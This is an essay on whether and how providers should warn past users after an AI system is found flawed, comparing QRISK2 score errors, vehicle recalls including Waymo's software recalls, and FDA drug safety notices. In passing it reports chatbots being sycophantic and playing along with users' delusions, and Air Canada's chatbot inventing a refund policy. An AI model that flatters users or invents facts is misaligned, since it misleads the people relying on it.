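# Warning past users when an AI system is found to be flawed

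## What a duty to warn past users consists of

Retroactive notification means telling people who have already used a system, or whom it affected, about a flaw found later. Car makers do this when they recall a model, laboratories when they correct a test result, and companies when they lose customers' data, usually because a law or professional rule requires it. A flaw here means a systematic departure from what the system was meant or claimed to do, so occasional errors do not count. The practice is new for AI systems, and the rules are incomplete.

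Suppose a chatbot overstates the maximum daily dose of a common medicine for six weeks before a pharmacist notices and writes to the company. The company corrects the model the same day, and anyone who asks afterwards gets the right figure. But a father has already copied the old figure onto a card inside his medicine cupboard, and a care home manager has pasted it into the sheet the night staff use. Neither has any reason to ask again, so the correction doesn't help them or the care home's residents, who never used the chatbot.

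The story is invented, but this kind of error is fairly ordinary. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested five models on questions about HIV medicines. One of them, the Chinese chatbot Doubao, advised leaving two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid, instead of the four that clinical guidelines require.

### A repaired system and its past outputs

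A past output is an answer, document or decision that a system has already delivered, and later changes to the system do not alter it. British family doctors (GPs) faced this problem on a large scale in 2016. SystmOne, a records system for GPs made by the software company TPP, included QRISK2, a formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. That April, TPP found that its version of QRISK2 mapped some medical codes wrongly when it filled in the form from a patient's record. Scores going back to 2009 might be inaccurate, according to an NHS letter that Pulse Today published. Scores were correct if the doctor had cleared the form and typed in the details by hand.

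TPP fixed the calculator's code by June. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), doctors could now rely on the calculator, but some patients still had wrong scores in their records. As many as 270,000 people were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, but only a "handful", whose scores the error had pushed across a treatment threshold, would need to see their GP again. Finding those few meant going back through the scores of the whole group.

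*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which classifies how disputes over AI systems end, makes the same distinction. It counts repair or withdrawal as an outcome for the system, and a reinstated benefit or a corrected grade as an outcome for the person. A dispute can easily end with an outcome for the system but none for the person. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline said it would update the chatbot, but the passenger who had relied on the answer got his money only after a tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

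### Four kinds of discovery

What a company learns after release decides what sort of warning would be any use.

The flaw may be a continuing safety defect, one still present while people use the system, such as chatbots' tendency to flatter users and play along with their delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran simulated conversations with two OpenAI models in 2025 and found the newer one, ChatGPT-5, less prone to this than ChatGPT-4o, though it still showed some sycophantic behaviour on almost every turn. A warning about such a defect is largely meant to get users to take care in future conversations or stop using the system.

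The wrong dose and the QRISK2 scores are systematic errors in past outputs. Such errors may no longer endanger new users by the time anyone hears of them, and the only purpose of the warning is to get people to find and check the outputs they kept.

A capability overstatement is a claim about what a system can do that later proves false or unsupported. Suppose the chatbot company had told clinics that its product checked every dose against an official drug reference when it did not. The company should then tell every clinic that bought the product on that promise, including any that received only correct answers. These clinics may want their money back. They may also have stopped doing their own checks, which seems to me more urgent.

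The last kind is a leak of user data, where the system's answers may have been good. In 2023, a breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and payment information. Users affected by such a leak need to know which of their details were exposed, but they don't need to recheck the chatbot's advice because of it.

### Four responses that are easy to confuse

A company that finds a flaw can fix the system, withdraw it, report the flaw to an authority, or warn the people concerned. In the QRISK2 case all four happened within about two months. TPP disabled the calculator as a precaution and then repaired it. The UK regulator for medicines and medical devices investigated, and announced that GPs would contact patients who had incorrect scores (MHRA, 2016).

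Often the public sees only a withdrawal. In January 2026 Google removed its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, for two questions about the normal range of liver tests, after The Guardian had found some of the information misleading. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) lists the two queries. Slightly reworded versions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, and Google said it does not comment on individual removals. Someone who had been reassured by one of the summaries the week before could not tell from its removal that it might have been misleading.

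Dealing with an authority is also separate from warning users. After the 2023 ChatGPT breach, Italy's data protection authority restricted the processing of Italian users' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done about the problem. Such a report can lead to improvements without any user hearing about it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for how AI developers should handle dangerous models after release, separates containing an incident from repairing its cause, and both from alerting government and notifying customers. It focuses on catastrophic risk, and the notice it describes is mostly about a service that has been cut back or switched off. Customers learn what happened and what they can use instead, but the paper says little about answers they have already received. O'Brien, Ee and Williams also thought it legally unclear, in 2023,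 what notice developers owed anyone.

Warning past users is also hard to find in the record of what companies do. Starting from 9,705 entries, Popchanovska and colleagues sorted the responses reported in news articles about AI incidents into 32 types. The most common was investigating the incident. Other types cover incident reporting, user recourse and denial, but none is specifically for telling people that an output they have is wrong. This is weak evidence, because journalists seldom see private emails to customers, so the practice may be more common than the news suggests.

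### Seven questions

Anyone defining a duty to warn past users has to answer seven questions. A rule that leaves one of them open tends to contain a loophole. The QRISK2 case provides concrete answers to most of them.

1. What triggers the duty? The trigger is the finding or event that starts the clock, and it could be a credible complaint, a confirmed fault or an actual injury. For QRISK2 it was TPP's own discovery of the coding error, before anyone had shown that a patient had come to harm.

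2. How soon must the warning go out? TPP found the error in April 2016 and sent practices the means to identify their affected patients on 9 June. The patients could wait much longer: a follow-up programme gave practices until 31 October 2017 to finish. EU product safety law, in the text that Eduverse's *Recalls, remedies and penalties* reproduces, asks for notice "without undue delay", which leaves room for argument.

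3. Who must tell? It might be the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, or the deployer, the business or public body that uses it in its own work. TPP told the practices and the practices told the patients. TPP also funded a payment to practices of £6.50 per affected patient.

4. Whom must they tell? A duty can stop at paying customers or extend to affected third parties, people whom an output harmed or who relied on it without ever using the system. The QRISK2 patients were third parties, since it was their doctors who used the calculator. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an order of priority, with safety-critical customers first and individual subscribers later.

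5. What must the notice say? The Irish consumer authority's form for product recalls, CCPC's *Template Recall Notice* (2024), asks for the precautions to take, the action expected of the consumer and the remedies on offer. That suits a faulty kettle. A notice about a past output also needs the exposure window, the period during which the flawed version was in use, and enough detail for a reader to recognise the bad answer.

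6. By what channel? The same EU law requires direct notice to every affected consumer whom the company can identify. Where it cannot reach everyone, the rules on recall notices at EUR-Lex turn to public announcement, or substitute notice.

7. How does anyone prove that it happened? Practices in the QRISK2 programme signed a declaration of how many records they had reviewed and how many patients needed a consultation, and had to confirm that they had contacted those patients. A practice that failed to sign could lose its payment. Joining was voluntary, though, and a declaration of contact is some way short of evidence that a patient's treatment changed.

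The answers constrain one another. A warning sent after the first credible complaint will contain less information about who is at risk, and a duty to warn third parties will depend on public notices, whose effect is harder to prove.

### Why chatbots are harder

TPP could draw up lists of patients because the calculator always gave the same score for the same record, the scores stayed on file, and each patient was registered with a practice that could contact them. A chatbot company may have none of these advantages.

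A chatbot's answers vary from run to run. In *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), six investigators asked six chatbots about antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure. Each investigator also asked one chatbot the same questions three times, in fresh browser sessions. The recommended daily dose sometimes did not change and sometimes differed by 1,000 percent, which makes the highest figure eleven times the lowest. These were free versions from the summer of 2025, and current models may well be more consistent. Because of this variation, a flaw in a chatbot may affect only some of the cases that meet its conditions, whereas a bad rule in a calculator affects all of them. Two people who typed the same question on the same afternoon may get different answers, so knowing what a person asked is not enough to determine whether they need a warning.

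Versions also change, often without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what AI companies disclose about the models they serve. Of the seven that ran both a consumer chatbot and an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model), none disclosed which dated version was answering in the chatbot. A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Providers presumably know more than they publish, so they may be able to work out when a flawed version was in use. A hospital must rely on the provider to tell it whether its own answers fall within that period.

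Announcing every change would not solve this. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that it would overwhelm users with trivial information, and that a clinician in acute care cannot realistically read update notes. They add that sometimes nobody logged the relevant change. Existing advice also tends to concern future use. Microsoft's guideline *Notify users about changes* tells designers to inform users when an AI system gains or updates a capability, so that users can adjust their expectations, but it does not cover what the previous version got wrong.

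Another question is who can warn users. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each company along the chain can generally see only the part it manages. Suppose the wrong dose came through a pharmacy's app. The model's provider knows that the pharmacy is a customer but not who asked about the medicine. The pharmacy knows its customers, but it may not know that the model was at fault until the provider says so. When developers download a model and build on it, there may not even be a list of the companies involved. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and reuse models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found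 no tracing tools comparable to those for ordinary software.

There may also be no record of the conversation, because the user deleted it or the service never stored it. In that case, neither the provider nor a pharmacy can look up who received the wrong dose.

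## Vehicle recalls, from posted letters to robotaxi software

American car makers have a list of who owns their cars, which a chatbot company may lack for its users. States register vehicles along with the names and addresses of their owners, so a manufacturer that finds a bad part can usually work out which cars contain it and whom to write to. US recall law depends on that list. Manufacturers also have to report how many cars they repair, so there are unusually good figures on how well the letters work. The arrangement makes less sense when the company that wrote the software also owns the car, because it would be notifying itself.

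### From a defect decision to a letter

A recall usually starts with the manufacturer. Under the federal vehicle safety statute (49 U.S.C. 30118 to 30120), a manufacturer that decides one of its products has a safety defect must tell the owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA can also investigate a defect and order a recall. Courts generally do not order recalls themselves. NHTSA seldom needs to issue an order, but its pressure has a large effect. Of the 997 recalls that NHTSA (2026) lists for 2025, it classes 123 as influenced by its own work, and those covered about half of the 31 million vehicles and items of equipment recalled that year.

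The manufacturer must file a report, usually called a Part 573 report (49 CFR Part 573), within five working days of its decision. The report, which NHTSA publishes, describes the defect and the danger, estimates how many vehicles have it, and explains how the company found the problem and what it plans to do. The deadline is counted from the decision, not the earliest complaint, so a long internal review can delay everything that follows, although NHTSA can penalise a company that should have decided sooner.

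The manufacturer must then send a first-class letter to each registered owner within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study that Congress ordered. The requirement covers every owner whose name and address the company can reasonably find in state records or elsewhere. The statute has no precise test for what counts as reasonable.

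The regulation on owner notices (49 CFR Part 577) fixes most of what goes into the letter. The envelope has to identify the contents as safety recall information. Inside, the owner must find:

- a statement that the manufacturer has decided there is a safety defect, and that this owner's vehicle is affected
- what can go wrong, under what conditions, and any warning signs or precautions
- the danger, such as a crash or an injury
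- the free remedy, when it will be available and roughly how long the work takes
- how to complain to NHTSA if the manufacturer or dealer fails to provide it

An AI company could reuse most of this list. But a recall letter needs no exposure window, because owners can tell from the vehicle identification number whether their vehicle is affected, without having to remember how or when they used it.

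Often the manufacturer has no repair ready when it must notify owners. It then has to send an interim letter about the defect and a second letter once the remedy is ready. By NHTSA's count, manufacturers had a final remedy within two months in 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles, evidently because bigger recalls tend to take longer. So the owners of nearly half the vehicles could get a timely warning but not yet a repair. A car maker can't wait for a fix before warning owners, and the same rule would make sense for a chatbot flaw that the provider has confirmed but doesn't yet know how to remove through training.

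The remedy is a repair, a replacement or a refund, at no charge to the owner. Manufacturers then send NHTSA quarterly reports on how many vehicles they have repaired and how many they cannot reach because the vehicles were scrapped, exported or stolen. NHTSA can order further letters if the response is poor, but it cannot force owners to take their cars to a dealer.

### How many owners respond

About a third of recalled vehicles still have their defect more than a year after the recall begins. NHTSA puts the weighted average completion rate at 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, counting only those with at least five quarters of reports. Its annual averages for 2014 to 2024 range from 61.5% to 73.4%, with little sign of steady improvement.

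Completion rates vary widely around the average, depending on the vehicle's age. The rate is around 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls as they get older. Owners of new cars return to the dealer who sold them the car for servicing or warranty work, and that dealer has their phone number and a reason to keep in touch. A twelve-year-old car may be on its fourth owner, who takes it to a local garage.

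Recalls of child seats, tyres and other equipment do much worse than vehicle recalls. NHTSA gives twelve annual averages for these products from 2021 to 2024. All twelve are lower than the vehicle figure for the same year, and ten are below 30%. NHTSA attributes this mainly to registration, since nearly everyone registers a car with the state but there is no similar record of who bought a booster seat. Registration can't be the only reason, because some owners will have thrown away outgrown seats or worn tyres before the notice arrives. The comparison is still discouraging for anyone hoping to reach chatbot users who never made an account.

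Even carmakers have unreliable lists of owners. Most buy registration data from companies that collect it from state motor vehicle departments (DMVs), clean it and resell it. If the DMV has one address and a toll road authority has a newer one, the company's software may pick the wrong one. In older campaigns, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address within a year, and NHTSA found that most manufacturers do not routinely look up the new owners. One manufacturer estimated that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. In one pilot, canvassers who went door to door found that nearly half of the registration entries were wrong, mostly because the owner had moved or sold the car.

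Manufacturers that send recall notices by first-class post can't easily tell when a notice has failed to reach the owner. They know a letter wasn't delivered if it is returned, but if a stranger throws it away, it looks the same to them as if the owner had read and ignored it.

NHTSA also has a website where anyone can check a vehicle for recalls, and most manufacturers offer something similar. These tools are cheap and don't require owners' addresses, but they only work if people think to check. In 2019 research by NHTSA, only 18% of those surveyed had used its site for this. An AI company that only posted a list of known flaws would probably do no better.

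### The Takata campaign

Much of what NHTSA knows about improving recalls comes from the recall of airbags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier. Their inflators could explode and send metal fragments into the car at high speed. The recall became the largest in American history. Under a consent order of November 2015, an independent monitor oversaw the campaign, and the car makers tried many measures beyond sending a single letter.

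Owners interviewed by the monitor had often received several notices but could not remember any of them. Many who did remember misunderstood the danger, thinking that the airbag might fail to inflate or that they would be fine if they wore a seatbelt. Others suspected a scam or mistook the letter for a dealer's sales pitch. The monitor advised manufacturers to write "kill" and "explode" instead of "defective", and to put a picture of the owner's model on the notice so that it looked less like a mass mailing.

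Changing the sender seems to have helped too. In 2019 several state DMVs sent letters under their own logo to about 4.6 million owners, and repair rates rose, in some places by more than 300%. A joint notice from a car maker and an insurer, sent using the insurer's contact details, had a completion rate 350% higher than the car maker's usual messages. In Virginia, the toll-payment organisation E-ZPass worked with the DMV and manufacturers to email about 37,000 account holders, and completion rates were eight to ten times those of other outreach. The DMVs, the insurer and E-ZPass had current contact details and weren't selling cars. The figures can't show which of these mattered more, which is a relevant question for an AI provider because it may have good email addresses but little trust from users.

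The ratios need care because NHTSA seldom gives the baseline rate. If an ordinary mailing brings in one owner in a hundred, ten times as many is still one in ten. NHTSA also concedes that vehicle recalls lack a body of peer-reviewed research linking particular messages to repairs. Under a grant programme, DMVs in four states notified people about 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them repaired, or about one in five. Some of those owners would presumably have gone to the dealer without the notice.

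Many owners got the message and still did nothing. About 40% of those the monitor surveyed in 2018 gave inconvenience as the main reason for leaving a recall undone. The repair is free, but owners may have to take time off work and go without the vehicle for a day, which is hard for a family with one car or a plumber with one van. Sending a mechanic to the owner's home raised completion rates significantly. Australia went further by temporarily refusing to register unrepaired Takata vehicles, and reached a 99.9% completion rate. NHTSA points out that a registration ban in the United States would hurt poorer households most, because they own more of the older cars.

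Old addresses, vague wording and suspicion of the sender seem likely to hinder AI warnings as much as they hinder vehicle recalls. But acting on an AI warning can take less effort. Someone who learns that a chatbot gave them the wrong dose only has to correct the card in their medicine cupboard, which takes a minute.

### Notices by email and on the dashboard

The compulsory recall notice is still a posted letter. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed requiring manufacturers to send an electronic notice in addition to the letter, for example by email or through the car's own systems. By April 2026 the proposal had not become a rule. NHTSA still described it as proposed and said only that it would continue to consider updates to the regulation.

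Some manufacturers notify owners by email and text without being told to, and a growing number of new models also show recalls on the dashboard screen. The message typically appears when the driver starts the car and returns every seven days until someone dismisses it. If the recall is still open after 90 days, the cycle begins again.

A dashboard message reaches whoever is driving, which no improvement to the postal list can achieve. The third owner, who isn't in the DMV's records, sees it as readily as the first, and the manufacturer can confirm that it arrived. A banner inside a chatbot would similarly reach people who come back to it. It would miss people who had stopped using the product and those who had only seen its answers second-hand, such as the residents of the care home with the wrong dosing sheet.

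### Repairs that need no visit

A car that can receive a message can often receive the repair the same way. Between 2021 and 2025, recalls that manufacturers fixed wholly or partly by over-the-air update, meaning software sent to the car through a wireless connection, covered about 21 million vehicles, adding up NHTSA's yearly totals. That is roughly one in seven of the vehicles recalled in those years. (A car in two recalls counts twice.)

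The best-known example is Tesla's December 2023 recall of 2,031,220 vehicles (number 23V838). It concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human driver is supposed to stay alert. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update that added stronger checks and alerts and didn't require a visit to a dealer.

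Private buyers owned these cars, however, so Tesla still had to write to them. The letter was useful even though the repair had already installed itself, because part of the flaw was what drivers had come to expect. Someone who had spent two years glancing at a phone while Autopilot steered could learn from the letter that the car had allowed too much inattention, and that they should change their habits too. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that had received it.

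Tesla's passengers got no letter, and neither did people in other cars or on the pavement. Recalls have never notified these people, and for most defects this hardly matters, since the owner gets the car fixed and everyone benefits. The omission is more interesting when the company itself owns the cars.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns the vehicles, and its software, which its filings call the automated driving system, drives them. The law treats that software as vehicle equipment, so a programming error can lead to a recall, just as a cracked axle can.

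In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the two combined to cause a fault. When a car stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive past while the red lights were flashing and children might be crossing.

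This case shows how far apart discovery, repair and recall can be. Waymo's monitoring recorded the earliest known case on 22 September, though the company recognised it as such only later. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by "Media Reports" according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo's safety board did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December. The filing, dated 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles and mentions 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

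The recall therefore began after the repair was finished. An earlier example is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed that May for 1,212 vehicles, which concerned software older than a November 2024 release. Because the repair is already done, this kind of recall only puts the defect, the dates and the company's account on a public record, which a regulator can then compare with what happens on the road.

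The fix did not stop Waymo cars from passing school buses. On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car was updated, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

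Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were loading and unloading.

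On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, so the agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

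A query is not a finding, and the fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the query came nearly a year later. Even if the incident rate had dropped a lot, most incidents could still fall in the longer period. Outsiders cannot check this without the total, which is confidential. The January case also suggests that some of the later incidents had a different cause, because in that case the software stopped and asked a human, who got it wrong.

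Still, the school bus recall shows a weakness in the completion rate, which only counts installations. Every vehicle had the remedy before Waymo filed, so the rate was 100%. For a new airbag, counting installations is nearly the same as counting solved problems, because a new airbag of a tested design is very likely to work. But a company can install an update to a learned system everywhere and find out months later that the behaviour is still there, or has come back for another reason. A chatbot provider that told past users "we have fixed this" might well have to write to them again.

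### Four more recalls in 2026

Waymo recalled its software four more times between May and November 2026. The table lists the five recalls from December 2025 on. The vehicle counts and dates come from Waymo's filings for the first three and from press reports for the two in November.

| Problem | Vehicles | State of the remedy | Date of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update in every car by 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
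| Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits from 20 April 2026, final remedy still in development at filing | 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update in every car by 29 June 2026 | June 2026, amended 2 July |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final remedy at filing, freeway driving suspended | 19 November 2026 |
| Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | Update complete on 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

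The flood recall followed a single event. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and carried on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep the fleet away from places where this might happen again. This kind of interim remedy is attractive because Waymo could apply it before it was able to make the car behave properly in a flood. A chatbot provider could similarly have its model decline questions about doses while the provider works on the answers.

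The construction-zone recall followed more incidents. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or that failed to recognise the roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

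The problem recurred in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall notice. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but their recurrence strongly suggests that the June update was at best a partial fix.

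The other November recall did follow a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic at a junction, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed.

### No owner to write to

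In its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo planned no letters to anyone. Its reasoning was the same each time. The flood filing notes that Waymo owns all the affected vehicles and has already applied the interim remedy, so that "there is no need for notifications to owners, dealers or distributors". (When NHTSA acknowledged that filing, it still included a reminder to submit a draft owner letter, presumably because the reminder is in its standard form.)

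This looks like a correct reading of the regulation, since Part 577 requires a manufacturer to write to owners and Waymo owned the cars itself. But it means a company can recall its entire fleet five times in a year without having to notify anyone who rode in it.

Some of the cars had people inside. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the San Francisco cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was "freaking out" as the lanes merged. Slade could tell that something had gone wrong without receiving a letter, but other riders might have needed one. Someone whose car had crossed a flooded road at reduced speed in 2025 could have taken it for normal, competent driving, and would have had no reason to think otherwise after the recall. Outside the cars, road workers, children getting on and off buses, and police officers at junctions also had an interest in knowing what the software tended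 to get wrong.

An ordinary recall letter gets the car to a garage and warns the person who will sit in it. For a private car, one letter can usually do both because the owner is the driver. Once the company can repair the whole fleet from its own office, no garage visit is needed and the rule no longer requires a letter, so the people at risk no longer get the warning.

When a vehicle's owner isn't its user, American law has either required the owner to pass on the recall notice or kept the vehicle out of service. A leasing company that receives a recall letter must send a copy to the person leasing the car within ten days, but only if the lease is for at least four months, so the rule doesn't cover taxi rides. Rental companies may not rent out cars with open recalls, and NHTSA notes that Maryland bars taxis and other for-hire vehicles from operating with one. Keeping the vehicle out of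 service is arguably better for passengers than a letter, since it protects them even if they read nothing. Waymo did much the same when it pulled its cars off the freeways.

There is a reasonable case, then, for not warning past riders, because those who came to no harm have nothing to repair or check. Waymo's riders book through an app, so the company could probably work out who was in which car, but if it sent millions of messages about faults it had already corrected, people would soon learn to ignore them. The case is weaker before a fault is fixed. Waymo's engineers identified the school bus problem in October 2025, and the last car got its update on 17 November. The filing lists no restriction on where the cars could drive in between. A message to the Austin and Atlanta school districts in those weeks would have taken very little effort, and bus drivers could have held children back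 until a Waymo had gone by.

There is no list of other road users to notify, so they have to rely on the public filing and newspaper coverage. This accidental form of substitute notice has worked reasonably well for Waymo, mainly because robotaxis are new and reporters follow them closely. A faulty tool for sorting insurance claims would be unlikely to get the same attention.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in Waymo's position. It holds the only copies of the model and can replace them all in an afternoon, and its users don't own any of them. If legislators copied the vehicle rule word for word, the company could file a report, install the update, and truthfully state that it had no owners to notify. The main exception would be models that people download and run themselves.

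The argument for not notifying past robotaxi riders also fails for chatbots, because a chatbot's past outputs remain after the flaw is fixed, whereas a taxi ride leaves nothing behind. A rule for AI would have to require notice to the people who received answers while the system was flawed. The provider would then need to know who those people were, and no state office keeps a register of them.

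## Drug safety communications

A drug company has no list of the people who take its pills, because it sells to wholesalers and pharmacies. Patients' names stay with the doctors who prescribe the drug and the pharmacists who dispense it. When a new risk emerges, the company has to warn patients through these professionals, with some help from the press. Many studies have tested how well this works, with mixed results. An AI provider whose model reaches people only through other companies' products would have to warn users in a similar way.

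### From a side effect to a new label

New risks often emerge after a drug is approved. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) cites a study which found that 32% of medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned out to have a safety issue once they were on the market.

The first evidence may be a few individual reports, which patients and health professionals can send to MedWatch, the FDA's programme for reporting side effects. A single report shows only that someone took a drug and then had a problem, so the FDA may require the manufacturer to run follow-up studies. A federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires manufacturers to send the FDA a yearly summary of new information that might affect a drug's safety and to describe what they have done about it.

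If the FDA decides people should know about a risk, it publishes a Drug Safety Communication, with separate advice for patients and professionals. It can do this when it has only a signal of a new risk, as Geller, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Changes in emergency department visits for zolpidem-attributed adverse drug reactions*. The process can therefore start earlier than in a vehicle recall, where deadlines run from the manufacturer's decision that there is a defect.

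Manufacturers may also send a letter to health professionals. The federal rule on these letters (21 CFR 200.5) is mostly about the envelope and, as FDA guidance points out, does not cover what the letter itself should contain. The rule's opening text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Mailing of important information about drugs*, asks manufacturers to use first-class post and a distinctive white envelope, and to keep that design for important news so that doctors will recognise it. The envelope for correcting a drug's advertising or label has a brown box on the front with the words "IMPORTANT CORRECTION OF DRUG INFORMATION", according to FindLaw's *Mailing of important information about drugs*. Such a correction is quite close to a notice about an AI system's past output, since the company is telling readers that something it told them earlier was wrong. The European counterpart is the Direct Healthcare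 Professional Communication, a letter or email to individual health professionals.

The manufacturer then changes the label, the official document that sets out a drug's uses, doses and risks. The most serious warnings go in a box on the label. Some drugs also have a Medication Guide, a leaflet that patients receive with the prescription. Patients can therefore get the new warning when they collect a refill, without anyone having to look up their addresses, but those who still have tablets at home have to wait until their next refill.

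The process for drug safety communications does not require anyone to search the records for patients already taking a drug and contact them. British GPs did this for patients affected by the faulty QRISK2 scores.

### Halving the dose of a sleeping pill

Zolpidem, best known by the brand name Ambien, is a sleeping pill. About 9 million Americans got it from retail pharmacies in 2011, and 63% of them were women, according to the FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013).

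The FDA approved zolpidem in 1992. The first label told doctors to tailor the dose to the patient and to start elderly or frail people on 5 mg, half the usual amount. Researchers already had data showing higher blood levels in women than in men, but no version of the drug had separate doses for the two sexes until 2011, according to *Zolpidem prescribing practices* (Norman, Fixen and colleagues, 2017). Intermezzo, a low-dose tablet for people who wake in the middle of the night, was the first to have them. Meanwhile, the FDA was receiving complaints about drowsiness and driving the next morning and required studies of blood levels, according to *Pharmacotherapy Treatment Options for Insomnia*.

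Driving simulations and laboratory tests suggested that a blood level above about 50 nanograms per millilitre could impair driving enough to raise the risk of a crash. In trials with about 250 men and 250 women, some 15% of the women and 3% of the men were still above that level eight hours after a 10 mg dose. For the extended-release version, which dissolves more slowly, the figures were 33% of women and 25% of men. People can be impaired while feeling fully awake, so patients could not be expected to notice the problem themselves.

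On 10 January 2013, the FDA announced that it was requiring manufacturers of the sleep drug zolpidem to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets and from 12.5 mg to 6.25 mg for extended-release tablets. The labels would also include a recommendation that doctors consider the lower dose for men. Doctors could still prescribe the old dose for either sex if the lower one did not work.

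The FDA told people already on the higher dose to keep taking it until they had asked a health professional what to do. This caution was probably sensible for a drug that people shouldn't adjust on their own, but it meant that a woman who had read the warning might keep taking 10 mg every night until she reached her doctor. A woman who had not read it depended on her doctor or pharmacist to bring it up.

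The new label took effect on 19 April. In a second communication in May, the FDA added that people taking the extended-release version should not drive the next day.

The evidence for the change is still open to dispute. Norman and colleagues found no published driving data supporting the recommendation. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem* cites a reanalysis of earlier data in which women cleared the drug more slowly than men but had no more adverse reactions. However, Norman and colleagues also describe a study of more than 400,000 adults in Washington State, in which new users of zolpidem had about twice the crash risk of non-users. That study supports caution with the drug in general, but not necessarily a separate dose for women. The FDA acted on blood levels and a plausible route to harm, without waiting for data on crashes.

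### What doctors prescribed afterwards

The simplest test is to compare new patients before and after the label change. Norman and colleagues did this with 400 patients of the University of Colorado's health system who were starting zolpidem, half before the change and half after. Among women under 65, the share who started on the low dose rose from 42% to 70%. Among men 65 and over, it was 34% before and still only 40% after, even though the advice to start elderly patients on the low dose was years old. Each subgroup had only 50 patients, so these figures are rough, and the difference among the older men could easily be chance.

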